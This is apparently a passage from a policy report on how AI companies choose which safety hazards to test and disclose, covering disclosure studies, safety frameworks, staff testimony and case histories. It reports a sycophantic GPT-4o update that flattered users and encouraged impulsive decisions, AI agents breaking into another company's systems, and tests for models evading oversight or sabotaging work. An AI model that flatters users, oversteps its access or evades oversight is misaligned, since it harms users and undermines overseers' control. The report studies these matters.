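Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. For each of seven kinds of social impact, they scored the detail in each report from 0 (no evaluation) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (results without much explanation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test).

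The study gives average scores for each quarter. Weighting these by the number of models gives the following averages:

| Models released in | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
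| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Reporting on bias fell by more than half between 2022 and the first half of 2025, and environmental reporting fell much further. Part of the decline could be due to a change in which developers were releasing models, but Reuel and colleagues also see a decline within single companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in some depth for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

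Only the last row covers the period after the European code was published. Most scores rose in that row, whereas displacement would have lowered them. This is weak evidence, because the row contains only 11 models and the average depends heavily on who made them. Google's reports average 1.30 across the whole period and Mistral's 0.32, so a few extra releases from either could change the average considerably. Developers had also presumably tested some of these models before the code was final.

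These scores measure disclosure, so a company that tests for bias but doesn't publish the results gets a zero. The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, and some of their answers suggest that this happens. Two gave explanations unrelated to rules on bioweapons. One said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and the other said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad.

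An interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business figures or "if regulation forces us". This is direct testimony that regulation can lead to tests that would not otherwise happen, but it comes from one person and does not show whether the staff who run a required test would otherwise have run a different one.

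Outside researchers' evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for the developers' own, so outsiders appear to fill much of the gap. But the method alone would produce a large difference in scores, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for evaluations of each kind of impact, while they gave a developer's report zero for every impact it left out. Outsiders can test a model for racial bias, but they need the company's records to learn how much energy the training used or how the company treated the people who labelled disturbing content. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned such labour.

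The researchers left out tests for biosecurity and similar hazards because they didn't count these as social impacts. We therefore can't tell whether reporting on weapons and cyberattacks grew while reporting on bias shrank, which is the most important comparison for judging whether safety effort has become concentrated.

### Public tests that miss loss of control

A count of test questions seems to show the opposite of the usual complaint. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) to the capabilities and tendencies that the European code tells developers to consider. They first compared this kind of judgement with human labels on a sample of 597 questions.

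On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether the model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own. By this count, loss of control would be the neglected hazard, even though it is on both short lists.

The choice of benchmarks explains a lot of this. MMLU, a general knowledge test, supplies 115,700 of the questions, and a test for social bias supplies 58,492 more. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on SecureBio, a specialised biology test, but it isn't one of the six benchmarks. Loss of control is also hard to examine with a quiz. To find out whether a model will try to escape supervision, a tester has to give it tools and a long task and watch what it does. A developer might spend weeks on one such test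 without adding to the count of public questions.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough for compliance with the European rules. Their figures support that, although they don't cover what developers test in private. The figures also show that the hazards regulators worry about most were not simply those with the most convenient tests. A developer that relied on published benchmarks would have had almost no way to assess loss of control, so the code should have given it a reason to build new tests.

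### Grades for frameworks and for current harms

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a more recent comparison. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Three of the areas are relevant here:

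| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |
| Z.ai | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" mostly covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "safety frameworks" mostly covers the companies' published policies. "Current harms" combines scores on safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarks, military work and the handling of serious incidents.

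The nine companies average about a D+ both for frameworks and for current harms. On a scale where A is 4, the five American companies score higher on average for frameworks (1.9) than for current harms (1.5), while the three Chinese companies score higher for current harms (1.4) than for frameworks (0.5).

Although the grades are roughly what one would see if SB 53 had led American companies to put their effort into frameworks, nearly all of the American gap comes from Meta and xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same grade in both columns. The Future of Life Institute reports that the five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the laws probably affected the frameworks. Mistral signed the European code but still got an F for its framework.

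The grades are a weak test of whether developers neglect unnamed hazards, because the "current harms" column measures something quite different. It includes how well a model resists misuse and whether someone can retrain it to drop its safeguards, both of which matter for biological weapons. It also captures little of the harm that concerns critics of the short lists. One of the institute's own reviewers called the column "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that benchmarks miss much of the damage from AI-linked psychosis, self-harm and the erosion of people's ability to think for themselves.

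A change in grades between editions would be hard to interpret too. The institute added two indicators to current harms in this edition, on incidents and military use, so a lower grade could reflect the new questions. It also gave reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions in the European code and American state laws. Reviewers were free to use their own judgement, but reading what SB 53 requires may well lead them to think more highly of a company that does it.

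### Patterns that came before the rules

The European code appeared in July 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Little of the data is recent enough to show an effect of either.

| Count | Period | Overlap with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | None |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | None |
| Reuel and colleagues | 2018 to September 2025 | The code's first quarter |
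| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2022 to 2025 | The code's first six months |
| Future of Life Institute | Evidence up to June 2026 | The code's first 11 months and SB 53's first five |

By March 2025, company safety research already concentrated heavily on alignment and testing, and almost nobody was publishing on chatbot addiction. Detailed reporting on bias and the environment had been falling for two years or more. These patterns predate the code and SB 53, so neither can have started them.

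Earlier official pressure may have contributed. In 2023 the British government promoted "responsible capability scaling", under which developers test for dangers and add safeguards as models improve. President Biden's executive order that year required companies to share safety test results for their most advanced models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to write frameworks for severe risks. The AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models, also dates from 2024, although nobody had yet settled the details. A company that anticipated these measures had reason to hire people to test for dangerous capabilities well before any law obliged it to.

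These efforts are also unlikely to be the main cause of the concentration. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were each founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks. The founders' concerns could have produced the same concentration without government involvement.

Repeating the topic search on documents from 2026 would take little effort and be worth doing. The search already covers cybersecurity, CBRN and mental health in the same documents, so it could show which of them grew after the rules. It would detect concentration better than displacement, because a subject that starts with ten papers out of 18,000 has almost no room to fall. Displacement could show up only as slower growth, in years when lawsuits and news coverage were increasing attention to mental health.

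### Staff, money and computing power

Papers and test reports are products of safety work and reveal little about how much staff and money went into it. The institute behind the index could not even assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Its published findings on staff are also too coarse to show which hazards safety teams work on. For instance, it found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

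In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, one person from a non-profit developer said it lacked the researchers to evaluate social impacts, and another, from a company, described designing new methods of evaluation as "incredibly time consuming". A developer must do this design work before it can evaluate a hazard nobody has measured, while for an established hazard it can often reuse an existing test. Equal budgets for two hazards could therefore produce very different numbers of published results, making the newer hazard look neglected.

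Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after incidents in 2026, which is one of the few concrete figures for a reallocation. The shift was large, but the engineers came from product work, so it doesn't show staff moving from one kind of safety work to another. It is also weak evidence for the effect of any rule, because it followed incidents.

Security, reliability and privacy don't correspond neatly to the legal lists either. Better security helps against nearly every kind of misuse. Privacy is only an example in the European code, and SB 53 does not list it. If 100 of the 150 engineers went to security and 25 each to reliability and privacy, most of the new effort would support work on named hazards. With an even split, two-thirds would go to reliability and privacy. The amount of safety work would also depend on whether the engineers stayed for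 two years or returned to product work after two months.

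## How safety teams inside AI companies set priorities

AI companies decide in private which hazards get their own tests, which hazards can delay a launch, and which go to another team or to nobody. The papers and tests they publish follow from these choices. OpenAI and Anthropic have described much of this process, but a written procedure is weak evidence that people follow it. Dated events, a survey of companies and statements from staff provide a partial check.

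### How a hazard gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) singles out two groups of hazards. OpenAI sets danger thresholds for "tracked" hazards, tests for them regularly, and can delay a launch because of them. "Research" hazards could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, so OpenAI promises to study them and develop ways to measure them. It handles the remaining hazards through its other policies.

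A hazard gets onto the tracked list, and then affects a launch, in roughly seven steps:

1. **Proposal.** Staff identify a possible danger from their own research, outside experts, industry groups, governments or "relevant legal and policy mandates".
2. **Threat model.** They describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and through whom. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews and approves this description.
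3. **Selection.** OpenAI tracks the hazard if it meets five criteria.
4. **Thresholds.** Staff define a "High" level of capability, which makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" level, which opens a new one.
5. **Tests.** Before launching a model that might reach a threshold, staff run automated tests. If the results are unclear, the advisory group can ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
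6. **Safeguards.** If the model has reached High, staff report on the planned safeguards and the group judges whether they are sufficient for launch. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development too.
7. **Decision.** The group makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

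OpenAI's advisory group cannot block a launch by withholding its recommendation, because the company's leaders can decide without it. The leaders also appoint the group's members and decide how much staff and money the process gets. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to overrule the group.

The five criteria in the third step largely determine which hazards receive this treatment:

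- *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already cause this harm with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
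- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately once it happens, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

A law can prompt OpenAI to consider a hazard, but being named in a law does not help the hazard meet any of the company's criteria. Nuclear weapons are on both the European and Californian lists, yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked list to its research list in 2025. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about these weapons and tests the refusals.

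OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's criteria are that a risk be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. Meta's list does not separately require that the risk be measurable.

### How Anthropic chooses, and what it does with doubt

Anthropic has relied more on consultation than on fixed criteria. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it drew on commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters, other companies and internal discussion. It identified CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research as the most pressing catastrophic risks, and cyber operations as an emerging one. It also considered high persuasiveness in models, but decided after consulting experts that this capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

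OpenAI dropped persuasion because the harm did not fit its definition of severe. Anthropic left it out for a different reason, so better tests might lead Anthropic to include it without changing OpenAI's decision.

Version 2.2 is no longer in force because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports covering all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management some influence over how Anthropic checks its risk assessments, though it doesn't necessarily let them add a hazard to the list.

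Once a hazard is on the list, doubt about it tends to create more work. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work, following a commitment it had made with an earlier model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof.

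Doubt can have the opposite effect for a hazard that isn't on the list. Anthropic left persuasion off its list partly because it was uncertain about it. Listing a hazard therefore not only leads to tests but also changes what a company does when the evidence is unclear.

Other companies explain their choices in less detail. Google DeepMind says its list comes from early research on where future models could do severe harm, but it doesn't describe a formal selection method. Meta promises to hold workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and to run new assessments if they find any. This is closer to the European duty to search for unlisted hazards, but it covers only catastrophic ones.

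### OpenAI's criteria applied to three hazards

The table below illustrates how the criteria work. The judgements in it are not OpenAI's, although OpenAI does track biological threats and has excluded persuasion. Its framework does not assess emotional dependence against the criteria.

| Criterion | Help with a biological weapon | Election influence campaign | Emotional dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
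| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes, through related skills | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps, if harms to many users count together |
| Net new | Yes, if the model gives novices substantial help | Perhaps, because it lowers the cost | Perhaps |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Criterion that decides | Net new | Severe | Instantaneous or irremediable |

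Help with a biological weapon easily meets most of the criteria. OpenAI can test whether a model gives useful advice at each stage of making and releasing a weapon, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads. The least obvious criterion is "net new". The risk can meet it even though governments could make such weapons long before 2021, because the definition takes into account the kind of attacker and the cost. A model creates a new risk if it lets someone with basic training do what previously took a team of specialists, but not if it only repeats a textbook.

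An election influence campaign has trouble meeting the severity criterion. Thousands of fake accounts might change the result of a close election, and the loser may have no practical way to reverse it. One person may now be able to run a campaign that once needed an office full of writers, which could make it "net new". However, a changed election result is not itself a death, an injury or a financial loss. It could conceivably lead to a war that kills thousands, but only through the choices of many other people, so the path becomes less plausible as the harm becomes more severe.

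Emotional dependence could count as severe under OpenAI's definition, which, unlike California's, does not require the deaths or injuries to come from one incident. If a product has 500 million users and one in 100,000 comes to grave harm, that is 5,000 people. The requirement that the harm be irremediable is harder to meet, because the harm builds up slowly and the company can change the model or direct users to help in time to prevent further deaths. But each death is irremediable for the person and the family, so dependence could be put on the list if the criterion were applied to individual harms.

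OpenAI gives a hazard tracked status only if it meets all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A hazard that clearly meets four and narrowly misses the fifth is not tracked. A company that instead scored hazards from 0 to 10 on each criterion and added up the points might produce a quite different list.

### The argument over short lists

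OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Few people can design a good test of whether a model can help with bioweapons, and fewer can judge whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. If these experts had to write threat models and safeguard reports for 20 hazards before each launch, they might do all of them badly.

Irreversibility is another reason to prioritize hazards such as engineered pandemics. If a chatbot makes some users dependent, complaints, studies and lawsuits will reveal the problem, and the company can learn from it. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model in 2025 after releasing it. A company can't learn from an engineered pandemic in the same way, so it has to do the safety work beforehand. It may make sense to spend the next hour of expert time on a hazard that allows no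 second attempt, even if a slower one will cause more harm over the next ten years.

The main objection to these criteria is that they favour hazards that are sudden and easy to measure, which are not necessarily the worst ones. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Learning to measure a new hazard takes money and staff, which a company may not provide until someone has shown that the hazard is measurable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked hazards as established areas with mature evaluations, so a hazard that nobody has studied starts at a disadvantage.

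OpenAI uses its research list to develop threat models and tests for hazards that are not ready for tracking. But it moved persuasion from the tracked list to policies outside the framework, without putting it on the research list. OpenAI promised to keep studying the persuasive and "relational" abilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, but it did not extend the review process for research hazards to this work.

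Slow harms can also be harder for companies to correct than they seem. Making a model less flattering may make it less popular, and people may take years to notice that they have lost a skill. Even when a company has a remedy, it doesn't help much unless someone is responsible for noticing when it is needed.

The argument for a short list is convincing when deciding which hazards should get the scarcest experts and be able to stop a launch automatically. It is a much weaker reason to have no thresholds for other hazards. Those hazards mostly need different specialists, so a second list with its own staff need not take much from the first.

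### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A company can also reduce its effort on a hazard that stays on the list. Some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, directly or indirectly, to the risk their models add beyond that of competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

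OpenAI's clause lets the company adjust its own requirements for a hazard if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability for that hazard without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

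Anthropic has broadened the conditions under which it could loosen its own restrictions. In 2023 it would do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. That wording was still in version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their limits, and that some had made the pledge depend on competitors.

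The reasoning behind these clauses is that if two models can give the same help with a weapon and only one refuses, an attacker will use the other. The refusing model's safeguards then make the world hardly any safer, but its developer still pays for them and loses some legitimate users to wrongful refusals.

Williams and colleagues raise several objections. To use the clause properly, a company would have to show that

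1. the competitor's model really has reached the threshold;
2. its safeguards really are weaker;
3. relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find the first of these difficult even for their own models. For the second, a competitor may keep some safeguards secret, so an outsider could easily underestimate them. The third can fail because an attacker may be able to do more by combining two models with slightly different abilities than by using either one alone.

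Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each decide that a 5% increase is not meaningful, the total risk rises by about 28%. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly expect a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

The competitor argument is weakest for harms to a company's own users. One chatbot's safeguards don't protect a lonely person who uses another, and the number of people harmed grows with the number of users. If a large company relaxes its safeguards against bad mental health advice, more people will get bad advice whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's clause covers only tracked hazards, so it does not authorise this. But if a hazard has no published threshold, a company can lower its safeguards without a clause or an announcement.

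Legal duties could limit the use of these clauses for named hazards. Williams and colleagues read the European code as allowing some comparison with openly available models when a company decides how well to protect its model from theft. They are less sure whether a company may use competitors to justify weaker safeguards against misuse and accidents. If the AI Office decides that it may not, the law would protect work on the hazards it lists from competitive pressure, but not work on other hazards.

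### What companies did and told a survey

In October 2024, Anthropic published a first-year review of its policy that listed its own lapses, which companies rarely do. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The change may be sensible, but it also shows that a company can respond to not following a procedure by changing the procedure.

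OpenAI's response to Astra is a more recent test. In version 2 of its framework, published in 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. It had not released a newer version by August 2026, when it decided that it could not rule out that level for Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

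According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. Continuing that work may comply with the wording, since OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. Either way, the delays are good evidence that concern about a tracked hazard can slow work at a leading developer. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before public release.

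The survey for the summer 2026 safety index covers more companies in less detail. The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how far they had put their safety frameworks into practice, and five answered: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". It had published its compliance framework only days before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so its answer may refer to that document rather than the one from 2025.

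The institute also asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or research areas without giving numbers. OpenAI's list included preparedness, tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability and alignment, but no group devoted to mental health or discrimination. Other departments may work on those problems, since the question was about technical safety research.

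OpenAI described its work on mental health in a box for extra comments. Its standard pre-launch tests now include how models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These tests use simulated users whose conversations change in response to the model. OpenAI also consults a council of well-being experts and has a $2 million grant programme for outside research, which drew more than 1,000 applications.

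Emotional dependence is not on OpenAI's tracked list, but OpenAI does test for it before launch. This is the best evidence in the survey about who handles an unnamed hazard. The answer does not mention a score that would stop a launch or a committee that must approve the results. A team that finds a problem with emotional dependence may therefore have to persuade the people in charge of the product, while a team that finds a High cyber capability can point to a published rule.

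Companies also answer the survey themselves and can use it to present their work favourably. Its questions on safety teams and frameworks did not cover how many staff work on each hazard or how much time compliance takes.

### What staff have said

Interview studies of people doing this kind of work began before ChatGPT and the current laws. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Organisations tended to act in response to pressure from journalists, customers or regulators, and it was often unclear who was accountable for the work.

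Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found three main obstacles: launch schedules took priority, companies rewarded measurable results while ethical problems were hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that staff depended on. People who raised problems often took some personal risk.

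These studies mostly concern fairness and similar issues, which are not on the short lists of hazards that regulators now name. They show that people working on such issues struggled to get time and authority well before the European code or SB 53. They also suggest that outside pressure can help, which is one reason to expect a law to increase effort on the hazards it names.

But work on catastrophic risks had similar problems. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The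 tests included those for dangerous capabilities, so pressure to launch can limit work even on the hazards a company ranks highest.

By August 2026, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research and safety, was saying that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new safety requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). She is a senior manager and was speaking publicly during a crisis, but the pauses OpenAI announced at the time support her statement.

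### Whether legal duties win staff and time

None of this directly shows that a legal duty leads companies to assign more staff to a named hazard or delay a launch because of it. OpenAI attributed its August delays to its own agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face and to the Astra results, and did not mention a legal requirement. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun on 2 August, so legal pressure may have played some part, but the attack and the company's own threshold seem sufficient to explain the delays.

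The most direct testimony is still that of the single interviewee who told Reuel and colleagues that regulation can force companies to run evaluations.

Compliance may require little new testing where the law covers hazards that a company already tracks. In OpenAI's compliance framework, the middle and upper tiers for biological and cyber threats repeat most of the wording that its voluntary framework uses for High and Critical. The same test results can therefore serve both documents, and the extra work is mainly reporting and legal review. Compliance should take more new work for manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking.

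Some of that work can help with other hazards. OpenAI's plan for responding to AI safety incidents covers more types of incident than the laws require the company to report, but it does not say which harms it has used the plan for.

The August pauses show that work on one hazard can also hinder other safety work. Safety and alignment projects were evidently among those waiting to move to more secure systems, since OpenAI said it would move them first. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. A project with a fixed allotment of 1,200 processor-hours would therefore use about 200 for monitoring and have 1,000 left for its own work. The delays and extra computing came from the company's own security measures, but a legal duty to take similar measures would have the same effect.

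Changes in management make it harder to trace how new laws affect safety work. In summer 2026 Heidecke left OpenAI, and the company placed its safety department under Glaese, as Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in the design and launch of models. The change could also make it harder for them to oppose the research managers they now work beside. If work on a hazard that the laws don't name slows in the following year, the laws and the reorganisation will both be possible causes.

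The available testimony comes mainly from senior managers, who speak for their companies, and from former employees, who may be unusually dissatisfied. It rarely includes the junior engineers who run the tests, the lawyers who prepare compliance documents, or the contractors who review harmful conversations. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Staff who work on hazards that regulators have not named would be especially useful witnesses, because they would know whether a colleague had moved to a named hazard and whether anyone had replaced that colleague.

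An interviewer could ask members of safety teams which projects their team had planned before a legal duty took effect and then dropped or postponed, and what the people assigned to those projects did instead. The answers would not show exactly what would have happened without the rule, since companies cancel projects for many reasons. But the interviewer could check them against plans, staffing requests and calendars from before the duty took effect. These records would come closer to measuring how much work the rule displaced than any count of published papers.

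## Case histories of AI harms before and after the law named them

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal plans, so the dates of public events are the next best evidence. They can show whether a developer was already working on a harm when a law named it, and which other pressures the company faced at the time.

The histories of three harms from 2025 and 2026 are fairly well documented: flattery and emotional dependence in ChatGPT, sexual images that people made with xAI's Grok, and break-ins by AI agents into other companies' systems during tests. Neither short list named the first two harms when they caused a scandal. Both lists already named cyberattacks and loss of control when the agents broke in, so the third case is a test of whether naming a hazard leads developers to put enough effort into preventing it.

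### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

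OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained what had gone wrong. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score and several other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

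Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests and gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. Some OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because of the good ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

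In this case, commercial pressure made ChatGPT less safe. In Tsoy's model, businesses pay more for a safer chatbot because accidents cost them money, but ChatGPT's users gave the fault good ratings.

OpenAI's account is also unusually direct evidence that it concentrated its safety effort on particular hazards. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and, for the most advanced models, included cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI used tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It admitted that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing sycophancy test with the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement". The final European code was still more than two months away and California had not yet passed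 SB 53, so neither could have required OpenAI to set these priorities.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if it could measure those problems only roughly. The second promise is more flexible than its Preparedness Framework, which requires a hazard to be measurable before OpenAI will track it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, by the summer of 2026, its standard pre-launch tests also covered emotional reliance.

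### Lawsuits and California's companion-chatbot law

OpenAI faced several lawsuits between the rollback and that survey. A California couple, Matt and Maria Raine, sued the company in 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also describes four wrongful-death suits that the press reported in November 2025, and other suits over violence by ChatGPT users.

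More suits followed in October 2026. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and other legal groups filed three. One concerns the suicide of a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, and the other two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states have also sued over harm to users. The claims in all of these suits are still allegations.

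OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The rollback in April 2025 only replaced one version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, so the model remained available for more than nine months afterward. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision to retire it, but OpenAI also had newer models to offer.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, began as a bill on 30 January 2025, according to *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The flattering update came three months later, so the bill was not a response to it. The bill became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

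SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, they must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

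An earlier version of the bill, described in a mid-2025 analysis by the California Legislature, would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists neither among the enacted law's main requirements.

The law therefore names suicide and self-harm, but not emotional dependence. An operator could apparently keep a lonely adult talking for ten hours a day and still comply, as long as it gave any required notice and had a proper suicide protocol. In April 2025, OpenAI was already testing its models' answers to questions about suicide. It had no test for flattery, and SB 243 does not require one. How far the law covers ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people use as a companion, is also debatable.

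OpenAI promised the sycophancy test in a post more than five months before SB 243 passed, citing the failed launch as its reason. The bill already existed, but the failed launch is enough to explain the decision. The later tests for emotional reliance are harder to attribute, because OpenAI could have added them in response to the lawsuits, the press coverage, the new law or its own earlier research. The effects of the law and the lawsuits are especially hard to separate, because SB 243 works partly by giving people another reason to sue.

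### What xAI's policy covered when Grok undressed people

At the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make thousands of fake nude images of real people, including minors. The social network X, where Grok is available, blocked it from undressing real people after an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

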